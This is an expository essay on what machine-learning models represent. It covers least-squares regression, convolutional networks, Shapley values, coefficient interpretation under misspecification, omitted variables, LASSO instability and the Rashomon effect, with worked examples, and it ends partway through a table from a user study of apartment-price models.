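# What learned models represent: interpreting linear models and convolutional networks

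## What is being asked when we ask what a model has learned

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function. A programmer chooses its general form, such as a weighted sum, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs match a set of examples well. Nobody writes down the relationships that the finished model captures, and in a large model nobody could list them by reading the numbers. Interpretability research tries to identify these relationships.

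Most models in this field come from supervised learning, which *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes in the standard way. Given n pairs (x, y), where x is a list of inputs and y is an outcome, the algorithm searches for settings θ that bring the function f_θ(x) close to y. The function also has to predict well for new cases. The paper's example is a neural network that uses age, existing conditions and other information to predict whether a patient in critical care will die. Each measured quantity is an input variable. Many papers call input variables "features", but people who study image networks use that word for a property of the input that some part of the network responds to after training.

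### Fitting a line by least squares

Here are four invented schoolchildren.

| Child | Age | Shoe size | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| C | 8 | 34 | 30 |
| D | 10 | 36 | 40 |

Suppose someone wants to predict the score from shoe size with a straight line, ŷ = b₀ + b₁x. The number b₁ is the coefficient of shoe size and b₀ is the intercept. Least squares picks the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

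S(b₀, b₁) = Σ (yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ)²

In words: take each child's actual score minus the predicted one, square it, and add up the squares. Squaring stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling, and it makes large misses expensive (one miss of 6 points costs as much as four misses of 3). The sum S has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. At that point its slope is zero in every direction, and solving for zero slope gives

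b₁ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²  and  b₀ = ȳ − b₁x̄

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, here 33 and 30. The shoe sizes differ from their average by −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the scores from theirs by −10, 0, 0 and 10. The top of the fraction is therefore 30 + 0 + 0 + 30 = 60 and the bottom is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so b₁ = 3 and b₀ = 30 − 99 = −69. The line predicts 21, 27, 33 and 39. Its squared misses add up to 20, and every other line does worse.

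With several input variables the same idea takes a matrix form. Let X have one row per child, a column of ones for the intercept and a column for each input variable. The solution is

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Xᵀy records how each input variable is related to the outcome, XᵀX records how the input variables are related to each other, and multiplying by the inverse of XᵀX corrects the first for the second. (The inverse exists only if no column of X is an exact linear combination of the others.) Because of this correction, a coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model. When we add age to the four children's data, the solution becomes −10 + 5 × age + 0 × shoe size, which fits all four scores exactly. The coefficient of shoe size drops from 3 to 0, although the children's shoe sizes and scores have not changed.

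### A convolutional network, step by step

A neural network chains many weighted sums together, and a convolutional network is a kind that suits images. A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The network slides a kernel, a small array of weights, across that grid. At each position, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, explain, it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Take a 4-by-4 image of a bright vertical stripe and a 3-by-3 kernel:

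```
image        kernel       sums       negatives set to zero
0 1 1 0     -1  0  1      3  -3      3  0
0 1 1 0     -1  0  1      3  -3      3  0
0 1 1 0     -1  0  1
0 1 1 0
```

In the top-left position, the kernel covers three rows of 0, 1, 1. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the sum is 3. One step to the right, the rows are 1, 1, 0 and contribute −1 each, so the sum is −3. The kernel fits in two positions across and two down. In general, a kernel k pixels wide fits in i − k + 1 positions across an image i pixels wide, if it moves one pixel at a time and stays inside the image.

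The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, this keeps the left column, where brightness rises from left to right, and sets the falling edge on the other side of the stripe to zero. In a real network, training determines the −1s and 1s, and most networks also add a learned constant to each sum before applying the ReLU.

A unit consists of one kernel and its grid of outputs, and each number in the grid is an activation. A layer holds many units side by side. *Looking at parameters*, part of Fleuret's lecture notes, gives the dimensions of a version of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Its first layer has 64 units, each with an 11-by-11 kernel that has one sheet of weights each for red, green and blue, or 363 weights in total. The second layer has 192 units, and its inputs are the activations of the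 first 64, so each kernel needs 64 sheets of 5 by 5, or 1,600 weights. Later layers also draw on larger patches of the image. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel on top of another 3-by-3 kernel depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Between some layers, a pooling step typically keeps only the largest activation in each small block, which makes the result less sensitive to exact position.

At the end, the network computes a score for each class (cat, dog, lorry) as a weighted sum. It turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

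Convolutional networks are closer to regression than they look. Dumoulin and Visin express sliding a 3-by-3 kernel over a 4-by-4 image as multiplication by a single matrix. Each of the four outputs is a weighted sum of all sixteen pixels, using the same nine weights in shifted positions and zeros everywhere else. Without the ReLU and pooling steps, a stack of such layers would multiply out to a single weighted sum of the pixels, which is a linear model.

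With those steps there is no formula for the best weights, so training has to approach them gradually, using a gradient. A gradient is a list of rates of change, one for each adjustable number, giving the change in some result per unit change in that number. In the shoe example, if the prediction for an average shoe size is held at 30 and the coefficient starts at 0, the rate of change of the squared error is −120, so raising the coefficient lowers the error. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.01, the coefficient goes to 1.2, then 1.92, then 2.35, approaching 3. Training a network adjusts all its weights this way at once. The network's error surface is usually not a single bowl, so two training runs can end with different weights and nearly the same predictions.

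Researchers who inspect a finished model use another gradient. They hold the weights fixed and compute how the output would change if each input changed slightly. As Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), for a linear model this gradient is the list of weights, whatever the input. In a network it depends on the image. For the top-left activation in the stripe example, the gradient is the kernel. For the activation to its right, the sum was −3 and the rule returned 0, so the gradient is zero and small changes to the pixels don't change the activation.

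### Function, data and world

The question "What has the model learned?" can be about the function, the data or the world. Questions about the function concern what output the model produces for each possible input, and by what steps. Questions about the data concern which statistical relationships among the recorded quantities that function reflects. Questions about the world include what would happen if somebody changed something. Whether any of these answers amounts to understanding the model is a separate dispute.

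Shoe size and reading level really are highly correlated among elementary school pupils, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the case to show how a correlation can vanish when we hold age fixed. For the one-variable line, 3 × shoe size − 69, "three points per shoe size" describes the function exactly, even for inputs that make no sense (a child with shoe size 20 gets −9). In the data, larger shoes do go with higher scores, but only because older children have both. B and C are the same age and read equally well, though they wear different sizes. In the world, buying a child bigger shoes will not improve their reading. Adding age to the model does not settle what would improve it either, because a child who misses a year of school still gets a year older.

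Fitting connects the function to the data. With squared error, the ideal predictor returns the average outcome among all cases with the given inputs, written E[Y | X]. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) build on this fact in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. If a trained model comes close to the ideal predictor, certain descriptions of the model also approximately describe the data, with an error that we can estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon, and insist that the two goals "must not be conflated".

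Freiesleben and colleagues use records from Portuguese schools, which grade from 0 to 20. A least-squares line predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is the pupil's Portuguese grade minus the average. Both numbers can be interpreted. The first is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, and the second is the strength of the association between the two grades (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). A three-layer neural network using all the available input variables cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights can't be interpreted this way. A large weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. The researchers therefore averaged the whole network's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade, and found a strong dependence only between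 grades 8 and 17. Outside that range the estimate was too uncertain to trust. They think it is hopeless to look for meaning in single parts of a network, though some researchers who study image networks disagree. Their own method shows only associations, and inferring causes from these takes further assumptions or an experiment.

Even within one method, the answer can depend on whether we ask about the function or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a single prediction among the input variables. The calculation reveals the variables one at a time, records how the expected prediction changes, and averages the changes over all possible orders. At each step, it must also fill in the variables that are still hidden. It can do so without regard to the variables already known, or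 with values that usually accompany them.

For child D, the model −10 + 5 × age + 0 × shoe size predicts 40, ten points above average. The first option attributes all ten points to age. The second attributes 4.5 of them to shoe size, despite its coefficient of zero, because a shoe size of 36 suggests an older child with an expected score of about 39. Chen and colleagues got the same kind of result with health survey data on 25,535 people, where body mass index received credit for the predictions of a linear mortality model that did not contain it.

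Chen and colleagues regard neither version as a mistake. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's function, and in their test on lending data the first version identified the changes that lowered the predicted risk of default most. They prefer the second version for a biologist looking for important genes. In a simulation where 40 out of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, it recovered more of the 40 than the first did. They count this as being true to the data, but a search for the genes that produce a response is a question about the world. The second version also gives credit to genes that are only correlated with the ones that produce the response, so its ranking is best treated as a list of candidates to test in the laboratory.

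A true causal statement about a model is especially easy to mistake for one about the world. For example, entering a larger shoe size into the one-variable model does cause a higher predicted score, but this doesn't mean that larger feet cause higher scores. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues that explanation methods by default explain the model rather than the world, lists this mistake as a separate kind of error.

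The field's best-known definition leaves some of this open. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about "relationships either contained in data or learned by the model". Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. The "or" lets the definition cover either the data question or the function question. The paper's preprint, *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), had mentioned only relationships contained in data.

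Murdoch and colleagues say that these techniques cannot verify whether a relationship is causal in the world. They do separate the question of what a model has learned from the question of how well it fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an interpretation captures what the model learned, and predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. An interpretation can have perfect descriptive accuracy even when the model has poor predictive accuracy. It then accurately describes a function that reflects little in the data.

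### Why linear models come first

Kindermans and colleagues argue that methods for explaining neural networks should work on a purely linear model, because it is the simplest neural network. Several popular methods fail this test. Linear models are also practical to test on, because researchers can write down the entire function, generate data in which they know which part of the input carries the outcome, and calculate the correct explanation. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a large image network, and the fact that a picture looks sensible is weak evidence that it is right.

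A method that fails on a linear model may still be useful on deep networks, since whatever broke it might be absent there, but someone has to show that it is absent. Success on a linear model is limited evidence that a method will work on deep networks, because a linear model has no layers and no ReLU, and each of its coefficients belongs to a named input variable.

Even a linear model's coefficients need interpretation. Haufe and colleagues maintain that nobody can make sense of a model's behaviour without knowing the correlations or causal structure in its training data, since the same weights can play different roles with different data. Fleuret lists several things one can examine in a convolutional network, including the kernels, the activations, the gradient with respect to the input, and synthetic images that produce the strongest response. In a linear model, most of these reduce to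 the list of coefficients. The gradient is that list, and the input of a given overall size that produces the strongest response is proportional to it. There is little else to examine, so the difficulty is to say what a coefficient refers to.

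## Homelessness in Los Angeles: what a least-squares coefficient refers to

In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) use an ordinary least-squares regression to show how much the interpretation of a coefficient depends on believing that the model is correct. Their data cover 505 census tracts in Los Angeles (a tract is a small area that the US Census Bureau uses for its statistics). The model predicts the number of homeless people in a tract from six variables that describe its residents and buildings. They did not set out to explain homelessness.

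| Input variable | Coefficient | Usual standard error | Bootstrap standard error | Usual t-value | Bootstrap t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income (thousands of dollars) | −0.183 | 0.187 | 0.114 | −0.98 | −1.60 |
| Vacant property (%) | 4.629 | 0.901 | 1.385 | 5.14 | 3.34 |
| Minority residents (%) | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Residential land (%) | −0.050 | 0.171 | 0.112 | −0.29 | −0.45 |
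| Commercial land (%) | 0.737 | 0.273 | 0.390 | 2.70 | 1.89 |
| Industrial land (%) | 0.905 | 0.321 | 0.577 | 2.82 | 1.57 |

The textbook reading of the second row is that one more percentage point of vacant property goes with 4.6 more homeless people when the other five inputs are held constant. The standard error estimates how much a coefficient would typically vary between samples of tracts. The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Researchers conventionally treat a t-value above about 2 or below about -2 as evidence that the coefficient is not zero.

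The usual standard error comes from a formula that assumes the linear model is true. On that assumption, the average number of homeless people is exactly a weighted sum of the six inputs, and individual tracts scatter around the average equally widely everywhere. The bootstrap needs neither assumption. Buja and colleagues drew 505 tracts at random from the 505 in the data, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some tracts came up several times and others never. They refitted the regression on this new collection and repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times. The spread of the resulting coefficients is the bootstrap standard error. (A formula called the sandwich estimator, which does not assume a true model either, gave nearly the same values.)

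With the usual standard errors, the coefficients on commercial and industrial land have t-values of 2.70 and 2.82, large enough for many journals to accept as findings. With bootstrap standard errors, the t-values fall to 1.89 and 1.57. The t-value for median income instead grows in magnitude, from −0.98 to −1.60. The usual standard error is too small when the model's errors are largest in tracts with unusual values of the input. A few very industrial tracts with badly wrong predictions could have this effect, because the slope would change a lot depending on how many of them were in the sample.

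Both calculations give the same coefficients. But if there is no true weighted sum, 0.905 can't be an estimate of its industrial coefficient, and we need another account of what the number estimates.

### The best line through a curved population

Buja and colleagues define the coefficient as a property of a population. Let Y be the outcome, let X be the list of inputs with a 1 added for the intercept, and let E stand for an average over the whole population from which the data came. The population coefficients β are the numbers that minimise

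E[(Y − β′X)²]

where β′X is the weighted sum. The solution has the same form as the one for a sample, β = E[XX′]⁻¹E[XY]. If the variances are finite, it exists under the same condition too, whether or not the true relationship is linear. The coefficients from 505 tracts are estimates of this β, which gives the best linear approximation to the population.

The definition splits every outcome into three parts:

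Y = β′X + (μ(X) − β′X) + (Y − μ(X))

Here μ(X) is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs, the ideal predictor that Freiesleben and colleagues also started from. The first part is linear. The middle part is the nonlinearity, the systematic gap between the true averages and their best linear approximation. The last part is noise, the difference between one tract's outcome and the average for tracts with the same inputs. A more flexible model could capture the nonlinearity, but reducing the noise would require measuring more about each tract. The usual standard error treats both as noise. This mistake is hard to notice because the nonlinearity, by construction, averages zero and is uncorrelated with every input.

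Suppose Y = X², with no noise. With one input, the least-squares slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, the averages of X, X² and X³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The covariance is then 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, the variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the slope is 1. If X is uniform between 1 and 2, the same calculation gives a slope of 3. Brannath and Scharpenberg (2014), in *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients Under Mean Model Miss-Specifications*, derive a shorter formula for a + bX + cX² when the distribution of X is symmetric. The slope is b plus 2c times the average of X, which here gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 in the first population and 2 × 1.5 = 3 in the second. If X is symmetric around zero, the slope is 0, although X determines Y completely.

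The rule connecting X to Y is the same in all these populations; only the values of X differ. So two studies can use the same inputs and outcome, report different coefficients, and both be right. Buja and colleagues add that studies with several inputs may differ in how those inputs combine, which the published averages of each input may not show. How well a line fits also depends on the range of X. On the interval from 0 to 1, the best line for Y = X² misses the curve by up to 1/6. On an interval a tenth as wide, it misses by at most 1/600, and a linear model would look correct.

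Curvature also makes coefficients vary from sample to sample, even when there is no noise. Two points on Y = X² at 0.1 and 0.3 give a slope of 0.4, while two points at 0.5 and 0.9 give 1.4. The usual formula treats the inputs as fixed, so it omits this variation. The bootstrap includes it because each new collection of tracts has new inputs as well as new outcomes.

The statistician David Freedman objected to this kind of repair in 2006, asking why anyone should care about the uncertainty of an estimate of "the wrong parameter" if the model is wrong. Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter only needs a useful interpretation, and they offer one. A least-squares slope is an average of the slopes between all pairs of cases, weighted by each pair's squared difference in X. The four schoolchildren make six pairs. Children A and D differ by 6 shoe sizes and 20 points, so their slope is 3.33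 and their weight is 36. Children B and C differ by 2 sizes and no points, so their slope is 0 and their weight is 4. The weighted average over all six pairs is 240/80 = 3, exactly the least-squares coefficient. The calculation does not require the relationship to be a straight line. Similarly, in Los Angeles, after adjustment for the other inputs, the difference in homeless people between two tracts averages between 4 and 5 per percentage point of difference in vacant property.

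Brannath and Scharpenberg interpret the slope differently. Suppose we reweight the population with weights that increase linearly with X. The average of X goes up, the average of Y changes, and the change in Y divided by the change in X is the slope. This also holds for any population, whether or not the relationship between X and Y is linear. The slope then describes a change in the mix of existing tracts, which is different from changing a tract.

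These interpretations seem to me a fair answer for

 anyone who wants the overall direction and rough size of an association, provided the curve mostly runs one way. Freedman's objection keeps its force for a reader who wants to know about a particular case. For Y = X² between 1 and 2, the average slope is 3, but the curve's own slope is 2 at one end and 4 at the other.

### Holding the other variables fixed

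The textbook reading of a coefficient in a regression with several inputs includes the phrase "at constant levels of all the others". Buja and colleagues call this "strangely abstract", since we have to imagine pairs of tracts that match on five inputs and differ on the sixth. Few such pairs may exist. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, which Caspi (2023) presents as a recipe in *High-Dimensional Confounding Adjustment*, makes it easier to see what least squares does. We first regress the input of interest on all the other inputs and keep the residuals, which are the actual values minus the predicted ones. We then regress the outcome on those residuals, and the slope equals the coefficient from the full regression.

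For the schoolchildren, regressing shoe size on age gives a slope of 1.5 sizes per year. Children A and D have exactly the shoe size this line predicts for their age, B's is one size smaller than predicted, and C's is one size larger. The residuals are therefore 0, −1, 1 and 0. B and C have the same reading score, so the slope of the scores on these residuals is (−30 + 30)/2 = 0, the same coefficient that shoe size had when the model included age.

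In Los Angeles, the coefficient 4.629 likewise relates homelessness to the part of the vacancy rate that a linear model cannot predict from income, minority share and land use. These residuals are uncorrelated with the other inputs but can still depend on them nonlinearly, so the adjustment may be incomplete. This interpretation also works when it makes no sense to speak of holding the other inputs constant. If X and X² are both inputs, for example, each has a coefficient even though nobody can change one while holding the other constant.

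### Leaving a variable out

Since a coefficient depends on which inputs it is adjusted for, removing one can change its sign. Suppose Y = 2A − 3B exactly, where A and B both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A regression on both inputs recovers 2 and −3. A regression on A alone gives

Cov(A, Y) / Var(A) = 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4

In general, the slope of the remaining input equals its coefficient in the full model plus the missing input's coefficient times the slope of the missing input on the remaining one. When A is one unit above average, B is on average 0.8 above average, which lowers the result by 2.4 points, while A itself raises it by 2.

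More data will not move −0.4 towards 2, because −0.4 is the correct slope for predicting the outcome from A without knowing B. Economists call the gap omitted-variable bias, but it is a bias only if the goal was to estimate 2. The Los Angeles regression leaves out rents, shelters, policing, the weather and much else, and each omission may have shifted the coefficients by an unknown amount.

### When a coefficient measures an effect

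Adding every available variable does not solve this, since either coefficient can be the causal one. If A influences B, so that raising A by one unit raises B by 0.8, then Y changes by 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the regression on A alone gives this total effect. If B influences A instead, raising A by one unit leaves B unchanged and raises Y by 2, which is the coefficient from the regression with both inputs. The two situations can produce identical data, so choosing the right regression requires knowing from another source which variable influences which.

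*Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (Vowels, 2020) sets out what a causal reading requires. The inputs must include enough variables to block every route by which a common cause could link the input of interest to the outcome. The assumption that no unmeasured common cause remains is called ignorability, and it usually cannot be tested with the data. The model must also have the right functional form, and the other conditions of causal inference must hold, including that changing one case does not affect the others and that every kind of case has some chance of each value of the input. A well-run experiment that assigns the input at random prevents common causes from linking it to the outcome.

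The Los Angeles coefficients meet few of these conditions. Vacant buildings might attract homeless people, a declining local economy might produce both, or a visible homeless population might drive tenants away. If people move between neighbouring tracts, a change in one tract also affects the count in the next. So a city cannot use the coefficient of 4.629 to work out how many people would leave the streets if it filled its empty buildings.

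Researchers have made this leap many times. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes a study that regressed faculty salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5 per cent level, and people accepted it as strong evidence of sex discrimination. Breiman objects that the study focused on the model at the expense of the problem, and that conclusions from a fitted model are about "the model's mechanism, and not … nature's mechanism". The example with A and B also suggests that if discrimination affects who gets to publish in good journals, adjusting for publications removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. Vowels points out that replication does not protect against such mistakes, because a second study with the same structural mistake will tend to confirm the first.

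### Weight on inputs that play no part

When the true relationship is curved, a linear model can also give a substantial coefficient to an input that had no role in producing the outcome. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using health records of 14,407 people. They kept the real inputs but simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and they made the dependence on body mass index increasingly curved. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum through an S-shaped function. Even with moderate curvature, the regression started to put weight on irrelevant inputs.

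Vowels repeated the test with a version of the same data. The outcome depended on two inputs x₁ and x₂ through

σ((1 − q)(0.388x₁ − 0.325) + q(1.714x₁² − 1) + 1.265x₂ + 0.0233)

where σ is the S-shaped function and q sets the curvature, from 0 for a linear dependence on x₁ to 1 for a quadratic one. As q rose, the regression's predictions got worse and the coefficient of an irrelevant third input grew. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees and can follow a curve, kept a low error throughout. Its Shapley values gave the irrelevant input almost no credit.

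Vowels describes the third input as statistically independent of the outcome. That can't be the whole explanation, because an input that was independent of everything else would get a coefficient near zero in a large sample, however curved the relationship. A likelier one is that some irrelevant inputs are related to the relevant ones along a curve, as real health measurements may well be to age and body mass index. Such an input can stand in for the curve that the linear model lacks. The same thing happens in least squares. Let Y = X² with X symmetric around zero, and add a second input Z that equals X² plus independent noise of the same variance. The best linear approximation gives X a coefficient of 0 and Z a coefficient of 1/2. That is the best available linear prediction, and it is backwards as an account of what produced Y. (Irrelevant inputs can also get weight when everything is linear,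 if they are suppressor variables, which cancel noise in another input.)

Lundberg and colleagues conclude from their simulation that a tree model can be more interpretable than a linear one, even when both predict equally well. Their conclusion depends on trusting Shapley values as a summary of the trees, and they compare those values with raw coefficients, which are a different kind of measure. But the simulation undermines the common assumption that a linear model is safe to read because it is simple.

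Standard checks may not catch the problem. Breiman simulated a regression with seven inputs and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and the usual tests of fit did not reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Residual plots work well with two or three inputs, but William Cleveland, one of the inventors of residual analysis, conceded in a 1993 discussion that the method could not uncover lack of fit with more than four or five inputs.

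### Many coefficients, similar predictions

Even if the relationship is linear and no variable is missing, the data may determine the coefficients poorly when one input is nearly a linear combination of others, a condition called collinearity. Suppose A and B have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and Y = A + B. The difference between 2A and A + B is A − B, which has a standard deviation of only 0.14, while Y has a standard deviation of about 2. With a little noise in the outcome, A + B, 2A and 2B become hard to tell apart. Least squares has to determine A's coefficient from the part of A that B does not predict, and the variance of that part is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. The standard error is therefore about seven times as large as it would be for uncorrelated inputs, so readers can see from it that the coefficient is imprecise.

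Methods that choose among inputs often give no such warning. The best known is the LASSO, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It minimises

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ|bⱼ|

so every coefficient costs λ times its absolute size. The penalty λ is usually set by trying several values and checking predictions on data left out of the fitting. The penalty pushes small coefficients all the way to zero. With a single input, scaled so that its squares add up to 1, the LASSO moves the least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and stops if it gets there. With λ = 2, a coefficient of 3 becomes 2 and a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0. The result is a short formula, and it is tempting to read the surviving inputs as the ones that matter. If two inputs are near copies of each other, though, the penalty is about the same whichever one carries the weight, and accidents of the sample decide which one survives.

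Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, tested how much this matters. They predicted the logarithm of a home's value from 150 variables, using data on 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. In their main exercise they fitted models to 10,000 homes and tested them on the other 41,808. The LASSO explained 43.3 per cent of the variance in the test homes' log values, and least squares explained 41.7 per cent. Then they divided all the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000 and fitted a LASSO to each with the same λ, so that only the choice of homes differed.

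Each of the ten models left out more than half of the variables, but not the same ones. Mullainathan and Spiess found few stable patterns in the choice of variables, although the models all accounted for roughly the same share of the variance. They explain that correlated variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, can replace each other in a prediction. In their main exercise the LASSO dropped the number of dining rooms, and they warn against concluding that dining rooms are unimportant for house prices.

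Given enough data, the LASSO does find the right inputs under certain conditions. Only a few inputs can matter, and the irrelevant ones must not resemble them too closely. Caspi states the second condition numerically: when each irrelevant input is regressed on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than 1. Suppose that only rooms and floor area determined prices, both with positive coefficients, and that regressing the number of windows on them gave coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5, with all inputs on a common scale. The sum would be 1.1, and the LASSO could keep selecting windows however many homes were in the data. Mullainathan and Spiess consider such conditions unrealistic for their housing data. Nobody can check them directly either, because that requires knowing which inputs are relevant.

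The instability is most harmful when researchers use the LASSO to choose which variables to adjust for, because omitting a relevant variable can bias the estimate. Caspi illustrates a remedy with data on 90 countries and about 60 characteristics of each, testing whether countries that start out poorer grow faster, other things equal. A plain LASSO gave initial income a coefficient of zero. Double selection, a method by Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, runs one LASSO to predict growth and another to predict initial income, then fits ordinary least squares with every variable that either one selects. It gave a coefficient of −0.050 (standard error 0.016). Least squares with all the variables gave −0.009 (standard error 0.030), which is too imprecise to answer the question. Double selection makes the one chosen coefficient more trustworthy but leaves the others as unstable as before. It also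 doesn't screen out variables that are themselves consequences of initial income.

### How many good models there are, and what they share

Breiman had described the general problem sixteen years before the housing study. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. Suppose we want the best regression that uses five of 30 inputs. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and usually many of them give a squared error within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman wrote down three such equations as an illustration. They use 14 different inputs, and only one of these appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. A reader would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which inputs are important.

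Decision trees and neural networks show the same effect. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) summarises the argument that people who fit models to learn how data arose would be unable to determine which model generated the data.

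The argument is strong against anyone who fits one model, finds that it predicts well, and takes its coefficients to describe the structure of the world, but it is weaker against more modest interpretations. Breiman himself mentions one remedy, averaging many competing models. In a study of toxic chemicals, an average of regressions with four inputs each was more accurate and more stable than a single regression. The average is harder to interpret because it involves far more than four inputs.

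Another response is to interpret the predictions rather than the coefficients. Mullainathan and Spiess reason that a model which predicts well on new data must have found some structure, even if its coefficients do not show it. This works for cases like those in the data. The formulas A + B and 2A give nearly the same answer whenever A and B are close, as they almost always are at a correlation of 0.99. But when A = 1 and B = −1, they give 0 and 2. An intervention that changes A but not B creates such cases, so stable predictions help little with causal questions.

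Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, go further and treat the existence of many good models as mostly an advantage, at least for noisy data in tables. If many models predict equally well, an analyst can choose a simple one, and can also examine the whole set and report what its members have in common.

For the Los Angeles regression, we can do this by hand from the published standard errors. If we move one coefficient t usual standard errors away from its least-squares value and refit the others, the sum of squared misses rises by a fraction t²/498, where 498 is the number of tracts minus the seven fitted numbers. This follows from algebra, whether or not the model is true. Breiman's margin of 1 per cent corresponds to a t of about 2.23, which gives the ranges in the middle column. The last column gives approximate 95 per cent intervals, which extend 1.96 bootstrap standard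 errors either way.

| Input variable | Range within 1% of the best fit | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median income | −0.60 to 0.23 | −0.41 to 0.04 |
| Vacant property | 2.62 to 6.64 | 1.91 to 7.34 |
| Minority residents | −0.27 to 0.52 | −0.20 to 0.45 |
| Residential land | −0.43 to 0.33 | −0.27 to 0.17 |
| Commercial land | 0.13 to 1.35 | −0.03 to 1.50 |
| Industrial land | 0.19 to 1.62 | −0.23 to 2.04 |

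Every linear model within 1 per cent of the best fit has a positive coefficient for vacant property, and the sign changes only among models that fit at least 5.3 per cent worse than the best. For residential land, the coefficient is positive in some models within the 1 per cent margin and negative in others. Both columns are useful for industrial land, because every model within the margin for these 505 tracts gives it a positive coefficient, but the bootstrap interval includes zero, so a new sample of tracts might not. The 1 per cent margin is a convention, and with ten times as many tracts it would admit coefficients that the data clearly rule out.

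So the association between vacancy and homelessness remains positive even after accounting for Breiman's argument and the doubts about the usual standard errors. But both columns cover only linear models with these six inputs. Adding a seventh, such as rent, could move the vacancy coefficient outside either range, just as adding B to the regression on A changed A's slope from −0.4 to 2.

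## Apartment prices in New York: what people gain from seeing the coefficients

A regression with a few coefficients is the standard example of a model that people can understand. People usually expect that someone who sees the coefficients will anticipate the model's predictions, rely on them when they are right and notice when they are wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested these expectations in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected any data.

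The participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model to help them. The simpler of two models came from sales between 2013 and 2015, with rounded coefficients:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The other model kept these three numbers and added six input variables: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Each model explained 82 per cent of the variance in prices. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two predictions agreed to the nearest $100,000 and displayed only the rounded figure. Participants therefore saw the same predicted price with either model, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

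The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were randomly assigned to five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model, which used either two or eight inputs and had its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw its prediction. Everyone then estimated the selling price.

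### Predicting the model and following it

The first outcome was how well people could simulate the model, that is, guess its prediction before seeing it. If the model predicts m and a participant guesses u, the simulation error is |m − u|, a measure in dollars of how well the participant knows the function.

The second outcome was how far a participant's final price estimate was from the model's prediction on the ten ordinary apartments. Following the model was a good idea for these apartments, because its rounded predictions missed the true prices by about $165,000 on average, half the error of people who had no model. The averages below come from the version of the paper published in 2021.

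| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
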